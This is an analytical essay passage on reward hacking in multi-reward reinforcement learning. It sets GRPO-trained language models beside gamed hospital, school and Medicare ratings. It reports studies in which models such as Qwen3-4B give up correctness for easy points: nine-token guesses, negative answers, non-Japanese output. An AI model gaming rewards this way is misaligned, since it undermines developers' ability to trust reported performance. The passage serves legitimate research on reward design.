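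The easy behaviours were rare before training, when 4.9% of Qwen3-4B's mathematics answers were correct, 1.1% were short and only 0.5% were negative. The share of negative answers still rose to 100%, as the theorem leads us to expect. Negative answers were easy because any attempt to produce one succeeded. The rise also fits the idea that a policy picks up crude tricks it finds by chance, since one answer in 200 was enough to start from.

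Li and colleagues also added rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers into one sum. Both models learned to be brief first and then to give negative answers, much as Dunmore filled its sub-scores from easiest to hardest. Neither model went on to learn correctness, and accuracy ended below 2% with the other two rewards at their maximum.

### A rising total and falling accuracy

A model can switch to the easy goals quickly. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with more ordinary rewards. The model could earn up to one point each for a correct answer, for putting its reasoning and answer between prescribed tags, and for staying within a length limit. The length reward was a full point up to 2,800 tokens and fell steadily to zero at 3,000, so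 it never favoured a very short answer over a moderately long one.

Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the reward, which came from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2, a gain of about four points for each point of accuracy lost. The model's responses also became much shorter, although the length reward didn't require this. A short guess avoids the risk of running out of room before closing the tags, which a long solution may do.

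Yuan and colleagues then tested the trained model on three sets of competition problems, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Math-7B, an older model.

| Average over three tests (0–100) | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | DeepSeek-Math before | DeepSeek-Math after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.92 | 37.53 | 8.49 | 15.87 |
| Format | 25.58 | 94.36 | 19.93 | 97.80 |
| Length | 56.42 | 94.18 | 68.51 | 97.80 |
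| Average of the three | 45.97 | 75.35 | 32.31 | 70.49 |

Qwen3-4B lost a third of its accuracy, even though both models' results in the bottom row improved enormously. Its accuracy fell most on the hardest test, by three quarters, compared with about a sixth on the easiest, though the hardest test had only 30 distinct problems.

DeepSeek-Math's accuracy rose under the same equal weights, so a plain sum doesn't always sacrifice the hard goal. The model had been right only 8% of the time, which left little room for a drop, and learning to finish an answer in the expected form may have helped. Accuracy reached 18.60% when the weights changed during training, so fixed weights may have limited the gain slightly.

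Some of the damage may also come from GRPO. Yuan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the same sum with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to judge outputs instead of comparing them within a group. Accuracy ended at 54.34, close to where it started, but format reached only 53.47 and length stayed at 55.76. PPO may have protected accuracy, or it may just have made less progress on the easier goals. Each result comes from a single run, which makes it harder to tell.

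The pattern was milder when models answered questions from retrieved documents, with one reward for correctness and another for citations. Citations improved more than correctness, and on one of the two question sets correctness fell for both models tested. In one example, the retrieved text contained the answer, "Rob Davies". The model cited the right document but wrote a fluent description of a government department without naming him.

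In open-ended conversation, by contrast, a reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence rose together. They were strongly correlated, so work on one usually improved the others. Similarly, the student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example had reason to study when an hour of studying raised both test and homework scores. However, the same reward model scored the outputs in training and in the final test, so some of the gain may be specific to how that model scores.

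### A search agent with five rewards

Adding sub-scores can give a model more easy ways to earn points. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. The reward was the answer's word overlap with a reference answer, plus a score for how well the retrieved passages supported the answer, minus penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

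Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of test questions that the agent answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. By then its score for supported answers was about 88%. At step 1,302 its outputs became far too long and the run collapsed. Verma describes this step as the point where reward and accuracy diverged, although accuracy had begun falling well before it. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent the collapse, which recurred at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the fault lay in summing the scores, which rewarded good search habits whether or not the answer was right.

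But in another of Verma's runs, an agent trained on word overlap alone made more and more pointless searches and collapsed by about step 600, earlier than the agent with five rewards. Verma's explanation is that different rewards seldom stop varying at the same time, so a policy trained on several usually still has something to learn from. Auxiliary rewards may therefore keep the policy learning even as they steer it away from the intended goal.

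Part of the drop in accuracy could be noise if the 26.8% and 19.9% figures come from Verma's early tests, which used only about 36 questions per dataset. Later tests with 500 questions reversed the ranking of some neighbouring versions of the agent.

### Why the policy doesn't come back

A model that already earns every easy point should start learning the hard task. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives a short proof. If every output in a group earns the same auxiliary reward, that reward raises each score and the group mean equally, so it cancels out of the advantage and GRPO learns from correctness alone. This may be why R1-Zero's format reward did no obvious harm. The model could put its reasoning between tags and still reason at length.

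When all of Qwen3-4B's answers were under 200 tokens, correctness was likewise the only thing left to tell them apart. But GRPO can learn from correctness only if a group contains both right and wrong answers. With G outputs in a group and a probability p that each is right, the chance that all of them are right or all are wrong is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

as *Explorer-Zero* (2026) sets out. The second term, the chance of a group with no right answer, grows quickly as accuracy falls. Yuan and colleagues used groups of eight. If all their problems had been equally hard, 9% of groups would have had no right answer at step 35, and 47% at step 40. Since real problems differ in difficulty, the actual shares would have been higher.

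Larger groups help, but they soon take a lot of compute. To have a 90% chance of containing at least one right answer, a group needs 8 outputs when accuracy is 25.8%, 25 when it is 9%, and 230 when it is 1%.

A group with no correct answers can still push the policy in the wrong direction. If four of eight wrong answers are short, they each get a point for brevity and an advantage of +1, while the long ones get −1. The policy's answers become shorter, and correct answers that need more length become rarer in the next round. When every answer is short and wrong, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the usual charts of loss and accuracy can look stable while this happens.

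Training can even make a correct answer less likely when one does appear. Suppose each output in a group of eight can earn one point each for correctness, format and length. One output is correct but badly formatted and too long, so it earns one point. The other seven are wrong but short and well formatted, so they earn two points each. The correct output gets an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong one gets +0.38, so GRPO will make the only correct answer in the group less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) shows more generally that auxiliary rewards can give a correct output a negative advantage.

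The policy also loses variety. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on correctness was right on 50.3% of single attempts and solved 63.4% of problems within four. Trained on the sum, it was right on 20.7% of single attempts and solved 22.0% within four. Three more attempts added 13 percentage points in the first case and about one in the second, so the model trained on the sum was apparently repeating the same guess. A group of identical guesses is all correct or all wrong, so it gives GRPO no training signal.

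*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this loss of variety in a small simulation with three equally correct answers. Even when the policy began by choosing each answer equally often, it sampled one more often by chance, and GRPO reinforced that answer until it dominated. Answers that became too rare to be sampled couldn't recover.

Because of this trap, a policy can lose composite points as well as miss the true goal. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only if the answer was right, Qwen3-4B answered correctly in under 200 tokens 33% of the time. A policy that did the same, but guessed just before the 200th token if it hadn't finished, would always be brief and would be right at least 33% of the time. Under the plain sum, it would average at least 1.33 points, more than the 1.21 that the nine-token guesses scored. An optimizer that chose the best plan, as Dunmore did,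 would not have chosen the nine-token guesses.

Training can also stop completely. *CIGPO* (2026) reports a run on questions that require several pieces of evidence, in which malformed outputs filled every group. By step 200, every output received the same penalty of −2, which made every advantage zero. These outputs failed every goal, so the run wasn't an example of gaming, but it shows that GRPO can get firmly stuck producing whatever kind of output fills its samples.

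Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a milder case in *COPO*. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and nothing otherwise. A model with half a billion parameters learned the format within 40 steps and then stopped improving, because it never produced correct answers on most of the problems. The 0.1 reward was enough to teach the format because, in a group with no correct answers, rewards differed only by format.

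Han and colleagues present this as a cause of reward hacking, in which the model pursues the easy format goal at the expense of reasoning. Their small model is weak evidence for that because it could hardly solve the problems to begin with, so it lost little ability. A larger model in the same study, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on correctness alone and after 60 steps still got every answer wrong on 56% of its prompts. A policy can therefore produce few right answers on hard problems even when its training includes no easier reward.

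### How far the comparison with schools holds

We can correctly predict which rewards a model will pursue from what the English schools did. Schools added the ECDL because it earned many points for little teaching, and models learned to be brief or to follow a format because these were the most reliable ways to earn points.

A model can give up a hard goal more completely than a school would. Schools that entered nearly every pupil for the ECDL kept teaching mathematics and English, which counted double and which parents expected. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, lost two thirds of its training accuracy in five steps. Its reward set no minimum for correctness, and it had no equivalent of teachers who would refuse to drop mathematics or English.

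Schools can also change course more easily than trained models. When the government cut the value of vocational courses, head teachers could read the new rules and enter pupils for more GCSEs, because their staff still knew how to teach them. A model whose policy has collapsed must produce a right answer by chance before training can reinforce it, so correcting the reward may not be enough. But engineers, unlike schools, can go back to a copy saved before the collapse.

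Most of this evidence comes from small models. Li and colleagues' auxiliary rewards were also artificial, since no developer wants negative answers for their own sake and a sharp cut-off at 200 tokens is harsh for hard mathematics. But developers do reward brevity, and Liu and colleagues also saw correctness drop sharply as a 7-billion-parameter model learned to meet a length limit. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes sudden falls in both length and accuracy as a frequent result of length penalties under GRPO.

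Larger models don't always collapse. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with a reward for correctness plus a point for answers under 512 tokens. Early on, its typical answer shrank from 586 tokens to nine. The model then recovered and swung back and forth, finishing at 58% accuracy, compared with 71% when trained on correctness alone. It thus returned at least partly to the hard goal, as the effort argument predicts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta learned to reason within a 128-token limit and stayed above 55% accuracy, compared with 77% when trained on correctness alone.

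For most of the run in which negative answers earned the extra point, Qwen3-30B was about as accurate as the model trained on correctness. Its accuracy then fell to 4%, a drop that a shorter run would not have shown.

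## Stated weights and actual influence

A rater whose hospitals neglect a hard goal will probably think of giving that goal more weight. At Dunmore, nurses did move to surgery once survival's weight was high enough. But the percentages in a formula are often a poor guide to what determines a score. A sub-score with a weight of 20% can determine most of a ranking or none of it, depending on how much it varies and how closely it moves with the other sub-scores.

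### Spread and correlation

Suppose a hygiene inspection makes up 20% of the ministry's composite score, and every hospital gets full marks on it. The inspection adds 20 points to every total, so it has no influence on the ranking despite its 20% weight.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure influence by asking how much less the composite would vary, on average, if one sub-score were the same for everyone. They call this fraction the sub-score's main effect. When the composite rises in a straight line with the sub-score, the main effect is the square of the correlation between them. If the sub-scores are also uncorrelated with each other, it is

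main effect = (weight × standard deviation of the sub-score)² ÷ variance of the composite

Doubling a sub-score's spread therefore has the same effect as doubling its weight.

Their example is a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a weight of one third each. The three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. The main effect of publications is then 78%, and that of teaching and administration 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, but its own formula gives 11%.)

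The dean could remove this imbalance by dividing each sub-score by its standard deviation. But if teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7, each has a main effect of 66%, while publications have only 23%. Teaching and administration partly measure the same thing, and the composite counts it twice. The main effects add up to more than 100% because someone's teaching score also helps predict their administration score.

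### Influence in published rankings

Paruolo and colleagues calculated main effects for six published composites, including the 2008 world university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. The last column below shows each of that ranking's six main effects divided by their sum, to make it comparable with the stated weight.

| Sub-score | Stated weight | Main effect | Share of all main effects |
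|---|---|---|---|
| Academics' opinions | 40% | 81% | 36% |
| Employers' opinions | 10% | 54% | 24% |
| Staff per student | 20% | 21% | 9% |
| Citations per staff member | 20% | 38% | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 16% | 7% |

The number of staff per student, included to represent teaching, had twice the stated weight of employers' opinions but less than half the influence. Employers and academics probably admire many of the same universities, so the two opinion surveys reinforce each other.

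In the 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries, the weights ran from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income per person, but the main effects of all four sub-scores were between 78% and 84%. Rich countries tend to have long lives, high literacy and full schools, so each sub-score alone would rank countries in much the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

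Negative correlations can have the opposite effect. The Sustainable Society Index gave the same weight, two sevenths, to a country's sustainable use of resources and its contribution to a sustainable world. But resource use had a main effect of about two thirds, compared with less than a tenth for contribution to a sustainable world.

Different weights could have fixed that index. To make these two parts equally influential, and twice as influential as the other three, the weight on resources would have to fall to 0.16 and the weight on a sustainable world rise to 0.41. For the other four composites that Paruolo and colleagues tested this way, including the *Times* ranking, giving every sub-score its stated importance would require some negative weights, so a university would lose points by improving on those sub-scores. Influence can match the weights, as in the 2010 version of the Human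 Development Index, whose three equally weighted parts had main effects between 84% and 90%.

Main effects can help countries and universities decide what to improve, as the paper suggests, but they are only a partial guide. If a university hires more teachers and nothing else about it changes, its composite rises by the weight times the points gained, whatever the correlations among other universities. Correlation helps the optimizer only if work on one sub-score also raises another, as studying did for the student with a test and homework. Spread is a better guide, because a wide gap between the best and worst universities shows there are many points to gain.

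### The ends of the scale

The number of points an improvement earns also depends on where the rater sets the ends of the scale. Suppose the ministry gives equal weight to the share of a hospital's staff vaccinated against flu and the share of its appointments that start on time. Vaccination varies between hospitals from 60% to 70%, and punctuality from 80% to 90%. The ministry scores vaccination on a scale from 0% to 100%, but punctuality on a scale from 80% to 90%.

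composite points per percentage point = weight × 100 ÷ (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

| | Vaccination | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ends of the scale | 0% and 100% | 80% and 90% |
| Composite points per percentage point | 0.5 | 5 |
| Composite points between best and worst hospital | 5 | 50 |

The narrow scale makes punctuality count ten times as much. If the two sub-scores are unrelated and hospitals are spread out in the same way on both, punctuality's main effect is about 99%, because variance grows with the square of the spread.

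Suppose Burford can either vaccinate another 20% of its staff or start another 5% of its appointments on time. A manager who trusts the equal weights would choose vaccination, because it improves by four times as much, and gain 10 composite points. A manager who has checked the minimum and maximum of each scale would choose punctuality and gain 25. If the ministry never meant one percentage point of punctuality to be worth ten of vaccination, the second manager's choice raises the score more but serves the ministry's goals badly.

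A narrow scale is easy to confuse with narrow results, but they affect a sub-score's influence in opposite ways. Its influence rises when the ends of the scale move closer together, and falls when the ends stay fixed and the hospitals' results become more alike.

Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* (2024), changed the endpoints of the scales in two real composites without changing the data or weights. One was the 2022 Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. Its natural habitat indicator had a scale from 0 to 1, but every country fell between 0.252 and 0.786. Moving the endpoints to those two values widened the gaps between countries' scores on that indicator by 87%, which had the same effect as increasing its weight by 87%. Some countries rose or fell four places in the overall ranking, and one rose nine places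 in the part of the index that covers ecosystems.

The European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index ranks the 27 EU members on 33 indicators. One is the share of companies that use artificial intelligence. In 2022, a country needed 75% to get full points on it. Denmark led with 24%, worth 32 points out of 100. If 39% had been enough for full points, Denmark would have scored 62 and overtaken Finland for first place in the overall index. Two other pairs of countries with adjacent ranks would also have swapped places.

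The Commission had a good reason to set the limit high, since it wanted to compare results over many years and leave room for growth. But such limits can leave an indicator with little influence today. When Kelemen and colleagues set the ends of every scale to the lowest and highest values observed, they counted 11 changes in the ranking. They also used a computer to find the limits that would disturb the ranking most, and under those limits Belgium fell from 16th to 21st. No rater would choose limits that way, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical error.

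These calculations show that a government could rise in the ranking by studying the scales, but they aren't evidence that any government did. GRPO automatically gives more influence to rewards that vary more, so training pushes a model toward those rewards without any analysis of the scales.

### Spread within a group of outputs

Under GRPO, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies among the outputs for one prompt. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward in a plain sum correlates with the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and a large group,

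correlation with the advantage = standard deviation of the reward ÷ standard deviation of the sum

The advantage is the total reward, shifted and rescaled, so the square of this correlation is the main effect that Paruolo and colleagues calculate for rankings. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their main effects are 4% and 96%.

Rewards that are either 0 or 1 can also have very unequal influence. When a share p of outputs earns such a reward, the reward's variance is p × (1 − p). Suppose correctness and brevity have equal weights, 5% of a model's answers are correct, 50% are short, and the two are unrelated. The variances are 0.0475 and 0.25, so correctness has 16% of the influence and brevity 84%. If every answer becomes short, brevity has no influence. In training, a reward's influence can change from one prompt to the next, rather than over years as a sub-score's may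 in a university ranking.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect of spread by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy, and the other, which varied more, measured readability. These are the results for the small model Llama-3.2-3B.

| | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
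| GRPO on the plain sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Each reward rescaled separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one passage it produced a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. When the same model translated into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training. The last column in the table shows judgments from another language model that was not used in training. It rated GRPO more favorably for the other two models that Ichihara and colleagues trained on Japanese, and preferred their translations to the originals 66% and 53% of the time.

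The readability measures were also defective because they scored text in the wrong language highly. A heavy penalty on non-Chinese text reduced it to 1.2% of outputs under GRPO, so better measurement solved most of the problem. But the scale of the rewards also mattered. When Ichihara and colleagues kept the defective Japanese measure but rescaled both rewards by fixed amounts, calculated in advance from older translations, the model no longer sacrificed accuracy.

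A reward's spread can come from noise as well as from real differences in quality. In a simulation, Ichihara and colleagues gave three rewards the same underlying values but different amounts of random noise. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards. An erratic judge can therefore gain influence over training because of its errors.

### How normalization erases weights

GRPO also discards information when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues show this with two outputs and two rewards of one point each. They use the sample standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±0.71 in a group of two, rather than the ±1 that the population standard deviation would give.

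| Points for A | Points for B | B's advantage under GRPO | B's advantage if each reward is rescaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| 0 | 2 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.71 | +0.71 |

In the second row, B meets both goals and A meets neither, but GRPO reinforces B no more strongly than if it had met only one. Rescaling each reward before adding them gives B 0.71 for each goal, or 1.41 in total. In the third row, both outputs earn one of the rewards, so that reward has no spread and contributes nothing. B gets 0.71 for the other.

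The same division can cancel a carefully chosen weight. Suppose an answer earns 0.9 for being correct and 0.1 for being short, and the group again has eight wrong answers, four of them short.

| Output | Reward with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Advantage | Reward with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrong, short answers | 0.1 | +1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Four wrong, long answers | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

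With the unequal weights, the mean and the population standard deviation are both 0.05. A short answer is 0.05 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1. With equal weights, all these numbers are five times as large and the result is the same. A brevity weight of 0.001 would also give +1 and −1. Li and colleagues give the general formula for a group of n outputs in which K earn the only reward that anyone earns:

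advantage with the reward = √((n − K) ÷ K)

advantage without it = −√(K ÷ (n − K))

The weight appears in neither line. If only one answer in eight is short, it gets +2.65, however little the designer cares about brevity.

The weights take effect again when a group contains a correct answer. If one of the four long answers is right, it gets +2.61 under the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, and the short wrong answers get −0.22. With equal weights, the correct answer and the short wrong ones would all get +0.77. A small weight on brevity thus protects correctness only on problems that the model can already solve sometimes. A model that is right 5% of the time will produce no correct answer in about two thirds of its groups of eight.

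### Rescaling each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, turns each reward into a z-score within the group and adds the z-scores. If two rewards are unrelated, each then has half the influence. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, does the same, then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts to keep the size of the updates steady.

A designer who still wants unequal weights can apply them to the z-scores, as GDPO allows. In the group with no correct answer, a short answer then gets 0.1 × 1 = +0.1 and a long one gets −0.1, so the weight takes effect. The final rescaling would turn these scores back into +1 and −1 only if the other prompts in the batch also produced no correct answers.

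GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. In one, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, five times with each method. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% and 76.3%, respectively. When they instead used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, none of the outputs had the correct format.

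They also trained three models on mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on a set of difficult competition problems.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Every model became less accurate on these problems after training, though the loss was smaller with GDPO than with GRPO. Some of that loss may be a reasonable tradeoff for shorter answers. Before training, between 71% and 92% of the answers were over the length limit, and after training with GDPO, at most 7% were. On an easier competition set, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with GRPO and to 69.0% with GDPO.

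The smallest model learned the length goal first with both GRPO and GDPO, earning nearly every length point within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Liu and colleagues then tried smaller length weights and a length reward given only for correct answers.

Separate rescaling failed under harsher conditions. Li and colleagues included MO-GRPO in their tests with short answers, negative answers and fast programs. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within four attempts.

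| Auxiliary reward | Correctness alone | Plain sum | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| Negative answer | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Fast program | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.372 |
| 3 ms program | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.123 |

The model again shrank its mathematics answers to nine tokens. Rescaling helped the smaller Qwen3-1.7B slightly more, but the best improvement over the plain sum was only about 0.05.

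Two goals can have equal influence on the score even when one is easier to achieve. Suppose half of a model's outputs are guesses, always short and right 5% of the time, and half are worked solutions, always long and right 30% of the time. After each reward is rescaled separately, a guess gets +1 for brevity and an average of −0.33 for correctness, for a total of +0.67. A worked solution averages −0.67. Both rewards vary by the same amount after rescaling, but the choice between guessing and working fully determines brevity, while most of the variation in correctness is luck. Even if worked solutions were always right and guesses always wrong, their total scores would only tie.

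Separate rescaling also changes nothing for the group of eight in which the only correct answer was badly formatted and too long. That answer gets +2.65 for correctness, −2.65 for format and −2.65 for length, for a total of −2.65, the same as under GRPO.

Li and colleagues' proof that the easy output always wins doesn't cover MO-GRPO, so they calculated its behaviour numerically in the same simple model, with a hard output that succeeds 90% of the time when it doesn't meet both goals. The easy output won if the chance of meeting both goals was below about 18%. Above that, the winner depended on the starting policy. With a 20% chance and a starting policy that produced hard outputs nine times as often as easy ones, MO-GRPO kept the hard output and GRPO still lost it. Separate rescaling protects the primary goal less when that goal is harder to meet. When the success rate was 80% instead of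 90%, the chance of meeting both goals had to exceed 49% before MO-GRPO could keep the hard output.

This may explain why the experiments disagree. Many correct solutions fit into the 4,000 tokens that Liu and colleagues allowed, but few fit into Li and colleagues' 200, and almost no correct answers were negative. The translation rewards were even easier to satisfy together, because a sentence can be both accurate and readable. Translation accuracy was also a matter of degree, so even a group of poor translations would usually contain some better than others, and the model could keep learning from the difference.

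## Thresholds: performance that stops at the cut-off

Li and colleagues gave the whole brevity point to any answer under 200 tokens and none of it to any other answer, so an answer of nine tokens earned no more than one of 199. Institutional ratings use many cut-offs like this, partly because four stars are easier to publish, or to attach a bonus to, than a score of 3.87. Optimizers then have a strong reason to improve whatever falls just short of the cut-off and little reason to improve anything else.

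### What a cut-off does to incentives

Under the health ministry's ratings, a hospital needs 40 composite points for two stars and 60 for three. Suppose each star now brings in £1 million a year, and raising the composite by one point costs £200,000 a year.

| Hospital | Composite | Points needed for the next star | Cost of getting there | Extra income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burford | 37.5 | 2.5 | £0.5 million | £1 million |
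| Carrow | 50 | 10 | £2 million | £1 million |
| Ashby | 62.5 | – | – | – |

Burford gains by climbing to 40 points but has no reason to go further. Carrow would have to spend £2 million on its next star to earn £1 million, and Ashby already has the top grade, so neither has a financial reason to improve. Ashby could lose 2.5 points and Carrow 10 without losing a star, and both would save money. All three hospitals would then sit exactly on a cut-off, although patients would notice nothing special about 40 or 60 points. A fourth hospital with 10 points would have to spend £6 million to reach its second star, so it wouldn't try.

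Real hospitals can't predict their scores exactly. What counts for them is how far a little more effort raises their chance of crossing the line:

gain from extra effort = value of the reward × increase in the chance of reaching the cut-off

The increase is largest for a hospital that expects to finish close to the cut-off, and it shrinks towards zero for hospitals that expect to finish far above or below it. A cautious hospital will also aim slightly past the cut-off in case of bad luck.

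An optimizer can cross a cut-off without performing better by changing the recorded figure, changing which customers the rater groups together, or getting the cut-off moved. English ambulance services tried the first method, and American insurers have tried the other two.

### English hospitals and ambulances

Between 2000 and 2005 the English government rated its hospitals and ambulance services every year, from zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that the rating combined about 50 targets, but a few key ones decided most of the result. The government "named and shamed" poor performers, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this approach "targets and terror", according to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, an account from LSE, where Bevan was a professor.

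One target was for ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Recorded response times showed a spike at eight minutes. Honest improvements, such as parking ambulances closer to where emergencies tend to happen, would shorten journeys of every length instead of only turning many nine-minute journeys into eight-minute ones. The Commission for Health Improvement, which regulated quality in the health service, found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times, which is a more likely explanation for the spike.

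Emergency departments had a target of seeing patients within four hours. They met it for 96% of patients according to official figures, but for only 77% according to a survey of patients. Patients may misremember how long they waited or start counting from a different moment than the hospital does. Those errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to explain the 19-percentage-point gap.

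The ratings also did a lot of good. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland raised health spending as England did and had broadly similar goals, but they didn't adopt star ratings or punish managers for missing targets. By 2002, hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, and LSE reports that they went on falling faster in England than in the other three countries. Scotland later held its hospitals more firmly to their targets and caught up with England. Scotland's improvement makes it harder to explain the English results by something unique to England, although the countries differed in other ways and hospitals in all of them had reasons to make their figures look better than they were.

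Bevan had helped to develop the ratings while on secondment to the Commission, so he had a stake in their success. But he also publicised the gaming, and Nicholas Timmins came to the same conclusion about waiting times in a 2013 study for the King's Fund, a health policy charity. The English system therefore produced both false records and real improvements, though the improvements left some patients whom the targets didn't cover worse off.

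Bevan concluded that targets with sanctions work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate. LSE lists hospital waits, ambulance response times and school league tables as examples, and policing as a case where pressure to meet targets can make performance worse. Two of the good examples are doubtful, because a third of ambulance trusts manipulated their response times and English schools used GNVQs and computing certificates to gain league table points. The evidence that league tables work is that after Wales stopped publishing them, its exam results at 16 got worse relative to England's. Those results included some of the qualifications that schools were using to gain points, so part of England's advantage may also have come from gaming.

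### The fourth star in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people. Many of its members choose a private version, Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays an insurer to cover them. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, rates each insurer's contract from one to five stars. It averages up to 43 measures, according to CTeL's *Medicare Advantage (MA) Star Ratings*, and rounds the result to the nearest half star.

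Medicare Advantage contracts earn a bonus at four stars but not at three and a half. KFF's *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion on the Medicare Advantage Quality Bonus Program in 2026* shows how large the sums are. The American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* reports that about 64% of members are in contracts with four stars or more, and that the average rating for 2026 is 3.98. An average this close to the cut-off doesn't show that contracts cluster there, because a mixture of excellent and mediocre contracts could have the same average.

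Mergers are better evidence. A contract can include plans in different parts of the country, and the agency rates the contract as a whole. When an insurer merged two contracts, the surviving contract's star rating applied to both. Suppose an insurer had 50,000 members in a contract with 4.5 stars and 200,000 in another with three. By merging the second into the first, it could collect bonuses for all 250,000 members without improving anyone's care. MedPAC's *Examining the Medicare Advantage program*, a presentation by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, says that insurers merged contracts to raise their ratings. The mergers made the stars an even less reliable guide for people comparing the quality of plans in their own area.

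MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2018) recommends rating merged contracts as though the mergers had not happened, and the commissioners backed this by 16 votes to 0. Congress chose a weaker rule in 2018. From 2020, a merged contract would receive an average of the quality results of its parts. If the average reflects the number of members, the merger above now produces a rating of

(50,000 × 4.5 + 200,000 × 3) ÷ 250,000 = 3.3

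which rounds to 3.5, so nobody earns a bonus. But if the better contract is the larger one, with 200,000 members to the other's 50,000, the average is 4.2. This rounds to four stars, and the insurer still gets a bonus for 50,000 people in a three-star contract. MedPAC warned that averaging could still lead to unwarranted bonuses.

The second merger works because the better contract scored higher than it needed to for the bonus. An extra half star above the cut-off doesn't increase the bonus, although it does affect some other payments. By merging, the insurer can use that surplus to bring a weaker contract's members into a contract that still earns the bonus. A hospital with 70 composite points can't use its ten surplus points this way unless the ministry lets it merge with Burford.

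Insurers have also gone to court over the cut-offs. The agency uses cut-points to turn most measures into stars, and its rules limit how far these can move each year. SCAN Health Plan, a Californian insurer, sued after receiving 3.5 stars for 2024. It argued that the agency had compared the new cut-points with recalculated cut-points for the previous year instead of the ones actually used. A federal court agreed in June 2024, and the agency recalculated its ratings. Elevance, another large insurer, sued over the 2025 ratings because one contract had scored 3.749565, just short of the 3.75 that would have rounded up to four stars.

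An insurer that corrects a mistake in its rating isn't gaming the rating. But if the bonus rose gradually with the score, an insurer would have little reason to hire lawyers over less than a two-thousandth of a star.

### Do models stop at the cut-off?

The behavior of hospitals and insurers suggests that if a language model's reward stops rising at a cut-off, its outputs should cluster just on the rewarded side. For example, a model that earns a point for answers under 200 tokens should write answers of perhaps 150 to 199 tokens and use the space to reason.

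Both of the smaller Qwen models that Li and colleagues trained on the plain sum shortened their responses to nine tokens instead. The prediction depended on extra resources being needed to go far past a cut-off. An emergency department needs more staff to see everyone in two hours rather than four, so it has good reason to stop at four. A model loses no brevity points for being far below a length limit, and a bare guess is the surest way to meet the limit. Guessing gives up only the chance of being right, which was already small on hard problems. Running time also fell well below its cut-off, as Qwen3-1.7B earned a point for programs that finished in under 60 milliseconds and its programs ended up averaging 12 milliseconds.

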